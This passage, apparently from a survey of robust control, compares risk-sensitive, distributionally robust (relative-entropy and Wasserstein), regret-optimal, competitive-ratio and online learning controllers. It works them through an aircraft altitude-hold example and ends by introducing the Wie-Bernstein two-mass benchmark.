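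Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, established the general connection: among the controllers that meet a given H-infinity bound, the central one maximizes a certain entropy integral and is the risk-sensitive controller for long runs. In the running example, this entropy with its sign reversed is

−(1/2πθ) ∫ ln(1 − θ|T(jω)|²) dω,

where T is the closed-loop map from w to z. For small θ the integral reduces to the squared H2 norm. For larger θ, the logarithm adds a steep charge at any frequency where |T|² comes close to 1/θ, which is γ². A controller therefore has a finite cost per second only if its peak gain is at most γ. For the LQG gain of 1, whose squared peak gain is 2, this means θ can be at most 0.5.

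The integral also equals the upper bound that Bernstein and Haddad minimized instead of solving the true mixed H2/H-infinity problem, so designers who used that bound were in effect doing risk-sensitive control.

### The worst distribution behind the exponential

It may seem odd that a designer who trusts the noise model but dislikes bad luck should end up with the same controller as one who has no noise model at all. The explanation uses relative entropy, which measures how far a distribution ν departs from a nominal distribution μ:

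R(ν‖μ) = ∫ ν(η) log(ν(η)/μ(η)) dη.

The relative entropy of ν with respect to μ is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is also the average amount by which one observation from ν raises the log-likelihood of ν relative to that of μ, so when it is small, telling the two distributions apart takes many observations.

Petersen (2006), in *Minimax LQG Control*, proves the key identity, which in the notation used here reads

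(2/θ) log E_μ[exp(θJ/2)] = sup over ν of { E_ν[J] − (2/θ) R(ν‖μ) }.

The left side is the risk-sensitive cost under the nominal noise. The right side is an ordinary expected cost under the worst noise distribution, less a penalty for departing from the nominal one. To prove it, reweight the nominal distribution in favour of costly outcomes:

ν₀ = μ exp(θJ/2) / E_μ[exp(θJ/2)].

Substituting this into the definition of relative entropy gives, for any ν,

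R(ν‖ν₀) = R(ν‖μ) − (θ/2)E_ν[J] + log E_μ[exp(θJ/2)].

The left side is never negative, so E_ν[J] − (2/θ)R(ν‖μ) never exceeds the risk-sensitive cost, and equals it when ν = ν₀. For the controller whose cost is either 0 or 2, the reweighting raises the probability of the bad outcome from 0.5 to 0.73. This raises the expected cost to 1.46, and subtracting the penalty of 0.22 gives the 1.24 found above.

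The H-infinity game follows from the fact, also in Petersen's paper, that shifting the mean of unit Gaussian noise by a vector m produces a relative entropy of ½‖m‖². The penalty for the shift is therefore ‖m‖²/θ, or γ²‖m‖², which equals the opponent's penalty for a disturbance m in the H-infinity game.

With θ = 0.83, the worst distribution in the running example is white noise of the original intensity plus a drift of 1.98x, the same as the worst disturbance in the game. The variance of the height error is 1.20 under this distribution and 0.21 under the nominal noise. The drift makes the air's movement depend on the aircraft's height, which depends on the air's past movement. The ambiguity therefore allows the noise to violate LQG's assumption that it is white, as well as the assumption that it is Gaussian.

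### Minimax LQG

A penalty is awkward to specify, because few engineers could say what θ ought to be. Petersen, James and Dupuis (2000) instead gave the opponent a budget, in a method now called minimax LQG. (The 1980s method of the same name, described earlier, limits the noise spectrum instead.) The noise may have any distribution ν with

R(ν‖μ) ≤ d + ½ E_ν[Σ‖z‖²],

and the controller minimizes the highest expected cost. The constant d allows for errors in the noise model. The sum allows for errors in the plant model, where z contains the signals those errors depend on. Petersen shows that the set includes every linear model error with an H-infinity norm of at most 1, as well as some nonlinear errors.

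To solve the problem, the designer replaces the budget with a penalty weighted by τ. By the identity above, each τ gives a risk-sensitive problem that can be solved with two Riccati equations. The designer tries different values of τ and keeps the one with the lowest guaranteed cost. The method is also tractable with noisy measurements, unlike an earlier version that used a different constraint.

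In the running example, let the opponent spend 0.177 units of relative entropy per second, with no allowance for model error. The best choice is then θ = 0.5:

| Gain k | Cost under nominal noise | Highest expected cost within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (LQG) | 1.00 | 2.27 |
| 1.41 (minimax LQG) | 1.06 | 2.12 |

The method produces a controller that performs 6 per cent worse under the nominal noise distribution but 6 per cent better in the worst case. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely the nominal distribution is to be wrong, which the method does not determine.

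A relative-entropy set can also be larger than the designer intends. Petersen gives an example with a single Gaussian variable of variance 1 and a cost of half its square. If the only uncertainty is a shift of the mean by at most 1, the highest expected cost is 1. Over the smallest relative-entropy set that contains all these shifts, the highest expected cost is 1.57, reached by a distribution with the same mean as the original and roughly three times the variance.

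Petersen also tested the method on a two-state plant with noisy measurements over 500 steps. The plant's response to its input could be anything from half to one and a half times the modelled value. Standard LQG was slightly better when the model was exact, but minimax LQG was much better over the whole range of errors. The test varied the plant and kept the noise as modelled, so it is evidence about robustness to model error, not to a wrong noise distribution.

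Falconi, Ferrante and Zorzi (2023), in *Distributionally Robust LQG Control under Distributed Uncertainty*, raise another objection to a single budget for the whole run. In their example of an aircraft in wind, an opponent could use the entire budget at one moment, so the controller would prepare for an unrealistically strong gust at that moment and ordinary wind at all others. They give each time step its own budget, which can be larger when the wind forecast is less reliable. When the state is fully measured, the exact solution is a risk-sensitive controller whose θ changes over time.

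An opponent can sometimes raise the expected cost more by spreading the budget than by concentrating it. In one example, the total cost is the sum of ten independent copies of Petersen's variable, and the total budget is 5. Dividing the budget equally raises the expected cost from 5 to 15.7, whereas using it all on a single copy raises it only to 11.3. Concentrating the budget is more effective when some moments matter much more than others, as they may in a landing.

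### Economists' use of the method, and an objection

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent used risk-sensitive control and the relative-entropy identity to describe households and central banks that distrust their own models, with θ measuring the distrust.

Christopher Sims criticized the approach in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001). Someone who acts on a worst-case model behaves as if that model were true, and Sims argued that the implied beliefs may be unreasonable when stated openly. An uncertainty set chosen for mathematical convenience may also leave out the errors that matter most.

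Hansen and Sargent address the first point by choosing θ so that a statistical test on the available data would have trouble telling the worst-case model from the nominal one. The worst case is then at least a model that the data have not ruled out. This does not address the second point, since such a test gives no information about models outside the set.

In the running example, the same check counts against large values of θ. If the worst-case distribution were true, a record of the air's movement would typically raise the odds in its favour tenfold every second with θ = 0.83, every 13 seconds with θ = 0.5, and every 13 minutes with θ = 0.1. An engineer with an hour of recordings that fit the nominal model could hardly justify a θ above 0.05, which gives a gain of 1.03. Doubts about the noise therefore barely change the LQG design here. A gain of 2.40 needs another justification, such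 as errors in the plant model or air that may behave differently in future.

### Wasserstein distance

The relative entropy R(ν‖μ) is infinite if μ is Gaussian and ν gives positive probability to any single value. An instrument that rounds each reading to the nearest 0.1 produces such a ν, so no relative-entropy set around a Gaussian contains it, even though the rounding is harmless.

The Wasserstein distance avoids this because it measures how far probability has to move:

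W₂(P₁, P₂)² = inf E‖ξ₁ − ξ₂‖².

Here ξ₁ has distribution P₁, ξ₂ has distribution P₂, and the infimum is over all ways of pairing them. Rounding moves each value by at most 0.05, so the distance is at most 0.05. Two Gaussian distributions with mean zero and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 are 0.5 apart. The distance has the same units as the disturbance, so a radius is easier to interpret than a relative entropy.

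Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control*, studied a discrete-time, finite-horizon LQG problem in which each noise distribution may lie anywhere in a Wasserstein ball around a nominal Gaussian. They proved that a linear controller is optimal and that a worst-case distribution is Gaussian, even though the balls contain many non-Gaussian distributions, for which a nonlinear controller might be expected to do better.

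Their proof bounds the cost of the original problem using two simpler problems. In one, the designer may use only linear controllers and the opponent chooses from a larger set, defined by covariances alone, which can only raise the cost. In the other, the designer may use any controller but the opponent may use only Gaussian noise, which can only lower it. For Gaussian distributions, the Wasserstein distance depends only on the means and covariances, so the two problems have the same cost, and the original problem must have that cost too.

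The designer therefore only has to find the worst covariances and solve an ordinary LQG problem for them. Taşkesen and colleagues repeatedly solve the LQG problem for the current covariances, calculate which permitted change would raise the cost fastest, and make part of that change. With ten states, ten inputs, ten measurements and a radius of 0.1, about 50 steps gave a highly accurate solution over a horizon of ten. The method was faster than a general-purpose solver at every horizon they tried. They measured only computing time, not how well the controllers perform.

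With a radius of zero, the controller is the LQG controller. A larger radius may change it less than expected, because the noises in the model still have zero mean and are independent of each other and over time. If the controller measures the state perfectly, the LQR gain remains optimal at any radius.

When the controller issues one command per second, and the air's movement and the altimeter error each have a standard deviation of 1, the Kalman filter gives each new altimeter reading a weight of 0.62. If only the altimeter error is uncertain, with a radius of 1, its worst-case standard deviation is 2 and the weight falls to 0.39. If both noises are uncertain with the same radius, their standard deviations grow equally and the controller does not change.

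### When a large radius leads to H-infinity control

The worst disturbance in H-infinity control follows the aircraft's height or repeats at a particular frequency. Both require correlation over time, which an opponent who must choose independent noise at each step cannot produce. Enlarging the balls in that model therefore never leads to H-infinity control.

In *The Distributionally Robust Infinite-Horizon LQR*, Hajar, Kargin and colleagues (2024) put a single ball of radius r√T around the distribution of the whole disturbance sequence over T steps, then let T go to infinity. If the nominal noise is white, the best controller approaches the H2 controller as r goes to zero and the H-infinity controller as r goes to infinity.

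For a fixed controller, the worst disturbance has a simple form. At each frequency, the opponent multiplies the amplitude of the nominal noise by

1/(1 − |T|²/λ)

and chooses λ so that the total change uses up the radius. With a small radius, λ is large and the noise stays almost white. As the radius grows, λ falls towards the squared peak gain, and the opponent adds more and more power near the peak.

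In the running example, this means that the air's true movement may differ from the assumed white noise by an extra movement of up to r metres per second, root-mean-square. The formula gives these highest average costs for three constant gains:

| Extra movement, r | k = 1 (LQG) | k = 1.5 | k = 2.40 (H-infinity, γ = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | 2.25 | 2.55 |
| 1 | 4.66 | 4.04 | 4.18 |
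| 3 | 23.1 | 17.9 | 16.0 |

The H-infinity gain is a poor choice for a designer who doubts the noise model only a little. At r = 0.5 its worst case is worse than LQG's, and it becomes the best of the three only when the extra movement is large.

A constant gain is not quite optimal for intermediate r. Hajar and colleagues proved that the best controller has infinitely many states, like the exact mixed H2/H-infinity controller. They computed its frequency response by repeated substitution, which they proved converges for scalar plants, and then fitted a controller with a chosen number of states. Earlier methods required solving a convex problem that grew with the length of the run, and they did not guarantee stability over infinite time. The same group had already treated the version that minimizes regret.

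*Distributional Robustness in Minimax Linear Quadratic Control with Wasserstein Distance* (Kim and Yang, 2021) reaches H-infinity control by a simpler route. The controller measures the whole state, and the opponent sees that state before choosing a new distribution at each step. The opponent's objective includes a penalty of λ times the squared Wasserstein distance from the nominal distribution, in place of a fixed radius. The solution needs only the H-infinity Riccati equation with γ² = λ, so a very large λ again leads to LQG.

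The nominal distribution here assigns equal probability to each recorded disturbance, and the opponent does best by shifting each one. In the running example with one command per second and λ = 5.5, the opponent enlarges every recorded gust by 45 per cent and adds a push of 0.13x away from the assigned altitude. The controller's gain is 0.71, compared with 0.62 for LQG.

Designers who prefer to specify a radius r can still use this controller. Kim and Yang prove that its expected cost under any distribution within the radius is at most

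λr² + V(λ),

where V(λ) is the value of the game with the penalty. Finding the λ that minimizes this bound is a convex problem with one unknown. If the recordings have mean zero and variance 1 and r is 0.5, the minimum is at λ = 5.5, and the bound is 3.86 per step. The LQG cost under the nominal noise is 1.62. The exact problem with a fixed radius at each step would need dynamic programming, which becomes impractical for plants with many states.

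Bounding the disturbance changes what happens at a large radius. In *Distributionally robust infinite-horizon control*, Brouillon, Martin and colleagues (2023) let the designer specify a bounded region that always contains the disturbance. As the radius grows, the ambiguity set comes to include every distribution on that region, even one that always produces the most harmful disturbance. Brouillon and colleagues call the result a generalization of H-infinity control, but it is closer to the bounded-amplitude designs described earlier because the bound applies to the disturbance's values, not its energy.

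### Choosing the radius from data

The radius should be just large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution. Brouillon and colleagues start from N independent recordings of the disturbance, each T + 1 steps long, and again give each recording equal probability. A controller in normal operation usually can't reconstruct the disturbance from its own measurements, so the recordings may come from laboratory tests with extra sensors or from detailed simulations of wind.

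With a radius of zero and no safety constraints, the result is the LQG controller for the mean and covariance of the recordings. This controller tends to do worse on new data than on the recordings because it is fitted to their accidental features. A positive radius guards against this. If very large disturbances are rare enough, statistical theory gives a radius for which the ball contains the true distribution with probability 1 − β. This radius shrinks as N grows and increases with the required confidence.

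The resulting guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − β over the random sampling of the recordings, the controller's true expected cost is no higher than the worst-case cost the designer computed. The expected cost is an average over future disturbances, so the cost of a particular flight may be much higher.

Brouillon and colleagues add safety constraints that limit the bad cases more directly. The designer picks a small fraction, say 5 per cent, and requires that the constraint violation, averaged over the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, be no greater than zero. This keeps the probability of a violation below 5 per cent and also discourages severe violations. The constraint must hold for every distribution in the ball. The designer computes the controller before operation by solving a single convex optimization problem, whose size grows with the number of recordings.

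When each recording is long, the guaranteed radius shrinks slowly as recordings are added. N points spread through a D-dimensional region lie about N^(−1/D) of its width apart, so the distance between the recordings and a smooth true distribution cannot shrink faster than that. A plant with one state and one measurement has two disturbances per step, so an 11-step recording has 22 dimensions, and halving the distance takes about four million times as many recordings. A radius chosen for a strict guarantee may therefore make the controller close to a pure worst-case design.

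The designer needs far less data with a Gaussian nominal distribution. If the noise is Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation near 1, then 100 independent readings determine the standard deviation to within about 0.14 with 95 per cent confidence, so a radius of 0.14 is enough. Brouillon and colleagues object that real noise may not be close to any Gaussian. For example, noise that is always +1 or −1 is at least 0.60 away from every Gaussian, however much data the designer collects.

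The objection matters less for a linear controller's average cost, which depends only on the mean and covariance of the noise. A ball that contains a Gaussian with the right mean and covariance therefore gives a valid bound on that cost, even if the true distribution lies outside the ball. The shape of the distribution matters for the safety constraints, which depend on how often large errors occur.

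The guarantee also assumes that future disturbances follow the same distribution as the recordings. Brouillon and colleagues formally assume that the statistics of any T + 1 consecutive steps stay the same over time. An autopilot designed from summer recordings therefore has no guarantee in winter, however many recordings there were. The designer can enlarge the radius to allow for the change of season, but has to judge how much to add, because the summer recordings don't show how winter weather differs.

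## Judging a controller against one that foresees the disturbance

H-infinity control minimizes the worst-case ratio of error energy ‖z‖₂² to disturbance energy, so the disturbances with the highest ratios determine the design, including some that no controller could handle well. In the running example, no autopilot can keep the error energy below the energy of a steady updraft. But for gusts at 5 radians per second, an autopilot that knew the air's movements in advance could keep the error energy as low as 0.04 times the gusts' energy, and LQG gives 0.08. The H-infinity gain of 2.40 gives 0.22, almost six times the minimum. The bound γ = 1.1 doesn't prevent this, because it allows a ratio of 1.21 at every frequency.

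Regret-optimal control compares the cost of each disturbance with the lowest cost that any controller could have achieved against it.

### The clairvoyant benchmark

A noncausal, or clairvoyant, controller chooses its inputs with knowledge of the whole disturbance, past and future. Nobody can build one, but a designer can calculate what it would cost. Sabag, Lale and colleagues (2021), in *Regret-Optimal LQR Control*, define the regret of a controller K as

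sup over ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 of { cost(K, w) − cost(K₀, w) },

where cost means ‖z‖₂² and K₀ is the best clairvoyant controller. The regret-optimal problem is to find the causal controller with the smallest regret. Both costs refer to the same disturbance, so a high cost is acceptable when even perfect foresight would not have helped much.

The definition relies on the fact that a single clairvoyant controller has the lowest cost for every disturbance if the controller can observe the state and the disturbance exactly. This clairvoyant controller is linear. If the noise has one known distribution, minimizing expected regret is the same as minimizing expected cost, because the expected clairvoyant cost does not depend on K.

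### Regret in the running example

For a disturbance at frequency ω, the plant satisfies jωx = u + w. Minimizing |x|² + |u|² under this constraint gives u = −w/(1 + ω²), with a cost of 1/(1 + ω²) per unit of disturbance energy. The regret of a constant gain k at that frequency is therefore

(1 + k²)/(ω² + k²) − 1/(1 + ω²).

With the LQG gain, the largest regret is 1, in a steady updraft. With k = 2.40, it is 0.54, at 1.4 radians per second. The best constant gain is √3, or about 1.73, with a worst regret of 0.5. No constant gain can do better, because at 1 radian per second the regret is exactly 0.5 for every k. Exact H-infinity design requires very high gains here, which bring the worst regret back towards 1, at high frequencies.

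A controller that also measures the air's speed can halve the best of these values. To see how, define

v(t) = ∫ e^(−(s−t)) w(s) ds, with s running from t to infinity,

a weighted sum of the air movements still to come. It satisfies v̇ = v − w. Differentiating x² + 2xv and integrating from rest to rest gives

‖z‖₂² = ∫ (u + x + v)² dt + ∫ (2vw − v²) dt.

The controller cannot affect the last integral, which is the clairvoyant cost. The clairvoyant law is u = −x − v, and the regret of any other law is the energy of u + x + v. A causal controller has to replace v with something it can compute now. LQG replaces it with zero, which is the average of future white noise. In a steady wind v equals w, and in fast-changing air v is close to zero. The regret-optimal law takes the midpoint:

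u = −x − w/2.

The error v − w/2 has magnitude ½ relative to w at every frequency, since

1/(1 − jω) − ½ = (1 + jω)/(2(1 − jω)),

so the regret is ¼ at every frequency.

| Control law | Worst regret | Frequency of worst regret (rad/s) | Worst ratio to clairvoyant cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = −x (LQG) | 1.00 | 0 | 2 |
| u = −√3x | 0.50 | 1 | 4 |
| u = −2.40x (H-infinity, γ = 1.1) | 0.54 | 1.4 | 6.8 |
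| u = −x − w/2 | 0.25 | all | unbounded |

The last law passes half of the air's movement directly to the control signal, so its average cost under white noise is infinite. Filtering the air-speed measurement makes this cost finite. With a filter time constant of 0.1 seconds, the average cost is 2.25, compared with 1 for LQG, and the worst regret rises to 0.33.

### Reduction to H-infinity and Nehari problems

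For larger plants, Goel and Hassibi (2020), in *Regret-optimal control in dynamic environments*, turn the regret problem into an H-infinity problem. A regret below γ² means that

cost(K, w) < γ²‖w‖₂² + cost(K₀, w)

for every nonzero disturbance. The right side is quadratic in w, so it equals the energy of a filtered disturbance w′. The designer computes the filter by spectral factorization, which finds a stable, causal filter with a given power at each frequency. In terms of w′, the requirement is an ordinary H-infinity bound of 1, and the designer lowers γ by bisection as before. Goel and Hassibi (2021), in *Regret-optimal Estimation and Control*, treat estimation in the same way.

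Regret-optimal control is therefore H-infinity control with a particular weight. In the running example with γ² = ¼, the weight on the disturbance is 0.89 at zero frequency and rises to 2 at high frequencies. Fast air movements get more weight because the clairvoyant controller handles them at low cost. The weight comes only from the plant and the cost function, so it does not reflect which disturbances are likely.

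Sabag and colleagues avoid the search over γ. They write the regret as the squared norm of Δ(K − K₀), where K and K₀ map the disturbance to the input and Δ is a known causal filter with a causal inverse. They split ΔK₀ into a part that uses only past disturbances and a part that needs future ones. The controller can reproduce the first part exactly. Approximating the second part with a causal system is a Nehari problem, which early H-infinity methods also had to solve. LQG omits the second part, as it replaced v with zero above.

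This version of the Nehari problem has an explicit solution. The optimal regret is the largest eigenvalue of a product of two matrices, each found by solving a linear equation. The optimal controller is the LQR law plus a correction with as many states as the plant. Sabag and colleagues also proved that no nonlinear controller has lower regret.

They tested the design on published models of an aircraft, a helicopter and a chemical reactor. Each number below is a multiple of the best value that any of the causal controllers tested achieved on that plant:

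| Plant | Average cost, regret-optimal | Average cost, H-infinity | Squared peak gain, regret-optimal | Squared peak gain, LQG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1.17 | 88 | 1.04 | 1.24 |
| Helicopter | 66 | 120 | 1.23 | 2.37 |
| Reactor | 12.9 | 16.8 | 1.22 | 3.35 |

Sabag and colleagues conclude that regret-optimal controllers generally come close to the optimum on both measures. This holds for the aircraft, but on the other two plants the average cost is far above LQG's. The running example suggests that this is because a controller with constant regret over frequency has the worst-case regret at every frequency, including those where LQG would have had almost no regret. On the helicopter, the average cost of 71.9 is nearly equal to the worst-case regret of 72.3.

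The results were better in simulations of a Boeing 747. Under white noise, the regret-optimal controller performed slightly worse than LQG and much better than H-infinity control. With a small constant disturbance added to the noise, it beat both. With a larger constant disturbance, H-infinity control was best and the regret-optimal controller came close.

### Ratios instead of differences

The competitive ratio compares the same two costs by division:

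sup over w of cost(K, w)/cost(K₀, w).

Comparing a controller with the clairvoyant one by the difference in their costs gives most weight to cases where costs are high, while using the ratio gives most weight to cases where the clairvoyant cost is low. In the running example, the LQG law costs exactly twice as much as the clairvoyant one at every frequency, and no causal controller has a lower worst-case ratio. In *Optimal Competitive-Ratio Control*, Sabag, Lale and Hassibi (2022) prove that the LQR gain likewise minimizes the competitive ratio for scalar plants in discrete time. For larger plants, the LQR controller usually differs from the one that minimizes the competitive ratio, which can again be found explicitly by solving a Nehari problem.

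*Competitive Control* (Goel and Hassibi, 2021) had earlier solved the problem by reducing it to H-infinity control of an artificial plant with twice as many states. On the Boeing 747 model, their controller's cost is at most 1.77 times the minimum achievable when the disturbance is known in advance. The ratio is 2.8 at every frequency for LQG and up to 43.3 for H-infinity control. Under white noise, their controller nearly matched LQG. Under the steady disturbance that was worst for it, it had the highest cost of the controllers tested, though still within the guaranteed factor.

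A controller designed for a low ratio has a high peak gain. On another helicopter model with eight states, Sabag, Lale and Hassibi report a worst ratio of 11.8 for the competitive controller and 679 for LQG. The competitive controller's average cost was 1.7 times LQG's, and its squared peak gain was 6.5 times that of H-infinity control. A designer mainly concerned with the largest possible error would not choose the competitive controller.

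### Preview of the disturbance

Some controllers can use measurements of a disturbance taken before it reaches the plant. For example, wind turbines can carry laser sensors that measure the approaching wind, and cars can scan the road ahead to adjust their suspension. Liu and Seiler (2026), in *Regret of H∞ Preview Controllers*, study controllers that receive the disturbance a fixed number of steps ahead. They add the previewed values to the plant's state, so standard H-infinity formulas still apply.

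As the preview gets longer, the lowest achievable peak gain approaches that of the clairvoyant controller and the optimal regret approaches zero. The proof starts from an LQG controller with preview, which follows the clairvoyant law but drops the terms beyond the preview window. Those terms decay geometrically, so the extra cost vanishes at the same rate for all disturbances of a given energy. The regret-optimal controller's worst-case regret is no larger than this controller's, so it also approaches zero.

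In the running example, an autopilot with τ seconds of preview can compute exactly how much the next τ seconds contribute to v. The remainder is e^(−τ)v(t + τ), so the optimal regret falls to e^(−2τ)/4. One second of preview reduces it from 0.25 to 0.034, and two seconds to 0.005. Preview beyond a few seconds would reduce the regret very little further on this plant.

### When the plant is uncertain

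The regret calculations so far assume an exact plant model. Liu and Seiler (2023), in *Robust Regret Optimal Control*, require the regret bound to hold for every plant in a set, but compare the controller with a clairvoyant one that operates on the nominal plant. If the real plant is harder to control than the nominal one, the regret includes costs that no controller could have avoided. If the real plant is easier to control, the regret may look small even though the controller performs poorly.

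Liu and Seiler (2025), in *Robust Regret Control with Uncertainty-Dependent Baseline*, therefore use a benchmark that knows both the disturbance and the true plant. The spectral factor now depends on the plant error in a complicated way, so they approximate it with a linear function and apply D-K iteration. Their example is

x(t+1) = (0.5 + 0.9δ)x(t) + 5w(t) + u(t), with |δ| ≤ 1,

which is stable for some values of δ and unstable for others. A regret-optimal controller designed for δ = 0 has a regret of 0.88 there, but its regret rises steeply as δ moves away from zero. Guarding against all values of δ raises the designed bound to 9.9 with the nominal benchmark and 14.1 with the plant-dependent one. These two bounds are not comparable, because the benchmarks differ. Measured against the plant-dependent benchmark, the controller designed for it did better than the other robust controller,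 especially for large errors. The linear approximation is not exact, however, and near δ = 1 the true regret exceeded the designed bound.

### Noisy measurements and uncertain distributions

With noisy measurements, the choice of benchmark is no longer obvious. Suppose a clairvoyant autopilot has all past and future altimeter readings but no direct measurements of the air's motion. If the altimeter shows a height error of 1 metre, an autopilot that corrects for it does better when the error is real, and one that ignores it does better when the altimeter is faulty. Goel and Hassibi (2020), in *Regret-optimal measurement-feedback control*, proved that no clairvoyant controller of this kind is best for every disturbance, and chose the one with the lowest average cost as the benchmark.

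*Distributional Robustness in Output Feedback Regret-Optimal Control* (Yan and Scherer, 2025) instead uses a benchmark with access to the disturbance itself. Its controller minimizes the worst-case expected regret over a Wasserstein ball of noise distributions. The controller acts on purified outputs, which are the measurements minus the predictions of a disturbance-free copy of the plant with the same inputs. The inputs do not affect these signals, so the design becomes a convex problem. Eliminating some of its unknowns reduces the computing time.

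Al Taha and Bitar (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets*, assume only that the mean and covariance of the disturbance lie near estimated values. Expected regret depends on nothing else, so the distribution may have any shape and the disturbances may be correlated over time. If only the mean is uncertain, with a squared error of at most r₁, the best feedback gains minimize

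(expected regret under the estimated covariance) + r₁ × (worst-case regret).

Uncertainty about the covariance adds another term, which depends on how the designer measures covariance errors. If the designer limits the sum of the error's singular values, the term is again proportional to worst-case regret. If the designer limits only the largest singular value, the term is proportional to expected regret under white noise, and a large radius leads back to LQR. Greater doubt about the noise can therefore move the design toward either minimizing worst-case regret or LQR.

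Al Taha and Bitar tested these controllers on a two-state plant over ten steps, estimating the covariance from 23 recorded disturbance sequences. With uncorrelated noise, the version that approaches LQR matched the best causal controller. With correlated noise, a controller that minimized worst-case expected cost was best in a narrow range of strong correlations. Outside that range, the regret-minimizing controllers did substantially better. Al Taha and Bitar gave each method the radius that worked best under the true distribution, which a designer would have to estimate from data. They also concede that minimizing regret may raise the worst-case expected cost.

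### Plants with finitely many states

Riccati equations and Nehari problems apply to linear plants. Polatov and Sabag (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Control for Finite-State Systems*, use dynamic programming for plants with finitely many states, inputs and disturbances. Their benchmark is given only the next k disturbances. After k steps, the causal controller has received everything the benchmark used, so it can reconstruct the benchmark's earlier decision. The calculation tracks the controller's present state, the benchmark's state k steps ago and the last k disturbances.

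One test concerned a store that must order stock before it knows demand. With 40 stock levels and 24 possible demands, the calculation has 38,400 combined states for k = 1 and 921,600 for k = 2. The table shows discounted costs when average demand switches at random between two rates 3 units apart.

| Lower demand rate | Stochastic policy, designed for rate 5 | Worst-case policy | Regret policy, k = 1 | Regret policy, k = 2 |
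|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19.0 | 57.5 | 44.3 | 39.9 |
| 8 | 45.2 | 51.4 | 41.9 | 38.5 |
| 16 | 113.0 | 72.2 | 78.9 | 82.0 |

The regret policies were best at the middle rate and never the worst. When demand stayed close to what the stochastic policy assumed, they cost more than twice as much as that policy.

### Learning during operation

Another approach lets the controller adjust its settings as it runs. *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues, 2019) calls H-infinity control "overly pessimistic" because it plans for the worst future disturbances, whereas the paper's controller adapts to past ones. The disturbances may be arbitrary as long as |w(t)| stays below a known limit. An opponent may choose the cost at each step, which can be any convex function that does not change too steeply. The controller is given a model of the plant and an initial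 gain K that stabilizes it.

After T steps, the regret is

(total cost of the learning controller) − (total cost of the best fixed gain in hindsight).

This benchmark also uses the whole disturbance sequence, but it must apply a single law u = −Kx throughout. The gain K must make the state decay at a specified minimum rate or faster.

Adjusting K directly is difficult because the total cost is not a convex function of it. Agarwal and colleagues use a disturbance-action policy instead:

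u(t) = −Kx(t) + M₁w(t−1) + M₂w(t−2) + … + M_H w(t−H).

K stays fixed and the controller learns the matrices M. The state is linear in these matrices, so the cost is convex. At each step the controller

1. applies u(t) and observes the next state
2. recovers the disturbance from w(t) = x(t+1) − Ax(t) − Bu(t)
3. calculates the cost that the current matrices would have produced if it had used them for the last H steps
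4. moves the matrices a small distance in the direction that lowers this cost, and brings them back into the allowed set if they have left it.

In a stable loop the effect of old disturbances fades, so the memory length H only has to grow in proportion to log T. For any fixed gain in the benchmark set, some disturbance-action policy with that much memory has nearly the same cost. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the regret grows no faster than √T log T, so the extra cost per step goes to zero as T grows.

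The policy class contains more than fixed gains, as the running example with one command per second shows. In a steady updraft of 1 metre per second, a fixed gain k leaves a height error of 1/k. Stability requires k to be below 2, so the cost per step is above 1.25. The policy u(t) = −0.618x(t) − w(t−1) removes the height error and has a cost of 1 per step, which equals the clairvoyant cost.

In *Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control*, Foster and Simchowitz (2020) later reduced the growth of regret to a power of log T for arbitrary bounded disturbances when the costs are known and quadratic. Earlier logarithmic bounds had needed a random component in the disturbance. *Online Control of Linear Systems under Unbounded Noise* (2024) extends disturbance-action policies to noise without a fixed limit.

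### Low regret, high cost and fragile loops

A learning controller can match its benchmark and still perform badly. At 1 radian per second, every constant gain in the continuous running example has twice the cost of the clairvoyant controller, so an autopilot with no regret against the best fixed gain would still have twice the clairvoyant cost. The gap can be much wider on other plants. *Competitive Control with Delayed Imperfect Information* (2020) notes that the best fixed linear policy may have a cost at least ten times the clairvoyant minimum. Goel and Hassibi add that when the disturbance's mean drifts over time, no fixed controller suits the whole run. The clairvoyant benchmark avoids this problem, but low regret against it guarantees only a cost close to the lowest possible, which may be unacceptable.

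The growth rate of regret is also a poor guide to individual failures. Suppose an aircraft leaves its altitude band at seconds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The violations never stop, but their share of the flight goes to zero, and so does the average regret they cause. *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty* (2021) notes that, in general, a bound on the number of mistakes keeps regret low, but the number of mistakes can be unlimited even when regret grows more slowly than T.

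A bound on a controller's regret can guarantee stability, but only if the model is accurate. If the controller's cost is at most a fixed multiple of a finite clairvoyant cost, its errors must die away after a disturbance of finite energy. *Implications of Regret on Stability of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2022) gives conditions under which a regret bound implies stability and under which stability implies a regret bound.

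The regret-optimal law for the running example shows how large the difference can be. Sabag and colleagues point out that the controller needs no disturbance sensor, because it can compute w from the change in the state. Here that means w = ẋ − u, which turns u = −x − w/2 into

u = −2x − ẋ.

The loop gain is (s + 2)/s, whose magnitude is above 1 at every frequency. If the aircraft responds even slightly late, the phase lag reaches 180 degrees at some high frequency where the gain is still above 1, and the loop becomes unstable. The law with the lowest regret therefore tolerates no delay, whereas LQG tolerates 1.57 seconds. Filtering the computed air speed with a time constant of 0.1 seconds raises the limit to 0.50 seconds. The constant gain √3 tolerates 0.91 seconds with a regret of 0.5.

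Discrete-time designs that act only on past disturbances avoid this instant feedback, but they have no guaranteed margins either. *On the Guarantees of Minimizing Regret in Receding Horizon* (2023) argues that regret-optimal laws lack the robustness guarantees needed to meet many safety requirements. Designers can constrain the state and input in the optimization, but the resulting problems become slow to solve as they grow. In 2023, minimizing regret efficiently over an infinite horizon while guaranteeing stability and safety was still an open problem.

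## How the designs compare in tests

At the 1990 American Control Conference, Bong Wie and Dennis Bernstein set a design problem as a common test for robust control methods. A spring of stiffness k joins two masses, m₁ and m₂, with no friction or damping. The controller pushes on the first mass but measures only the position of the second, so its force reaches the second mass only through the spring. When all three parameters equal 1, the controller should bring the second mass back to rest within 15 seconds of a unit impulse, using little force. The loop must also stay stable for any k between 0.5 and 2. A harder version makes the masses uncertain too.

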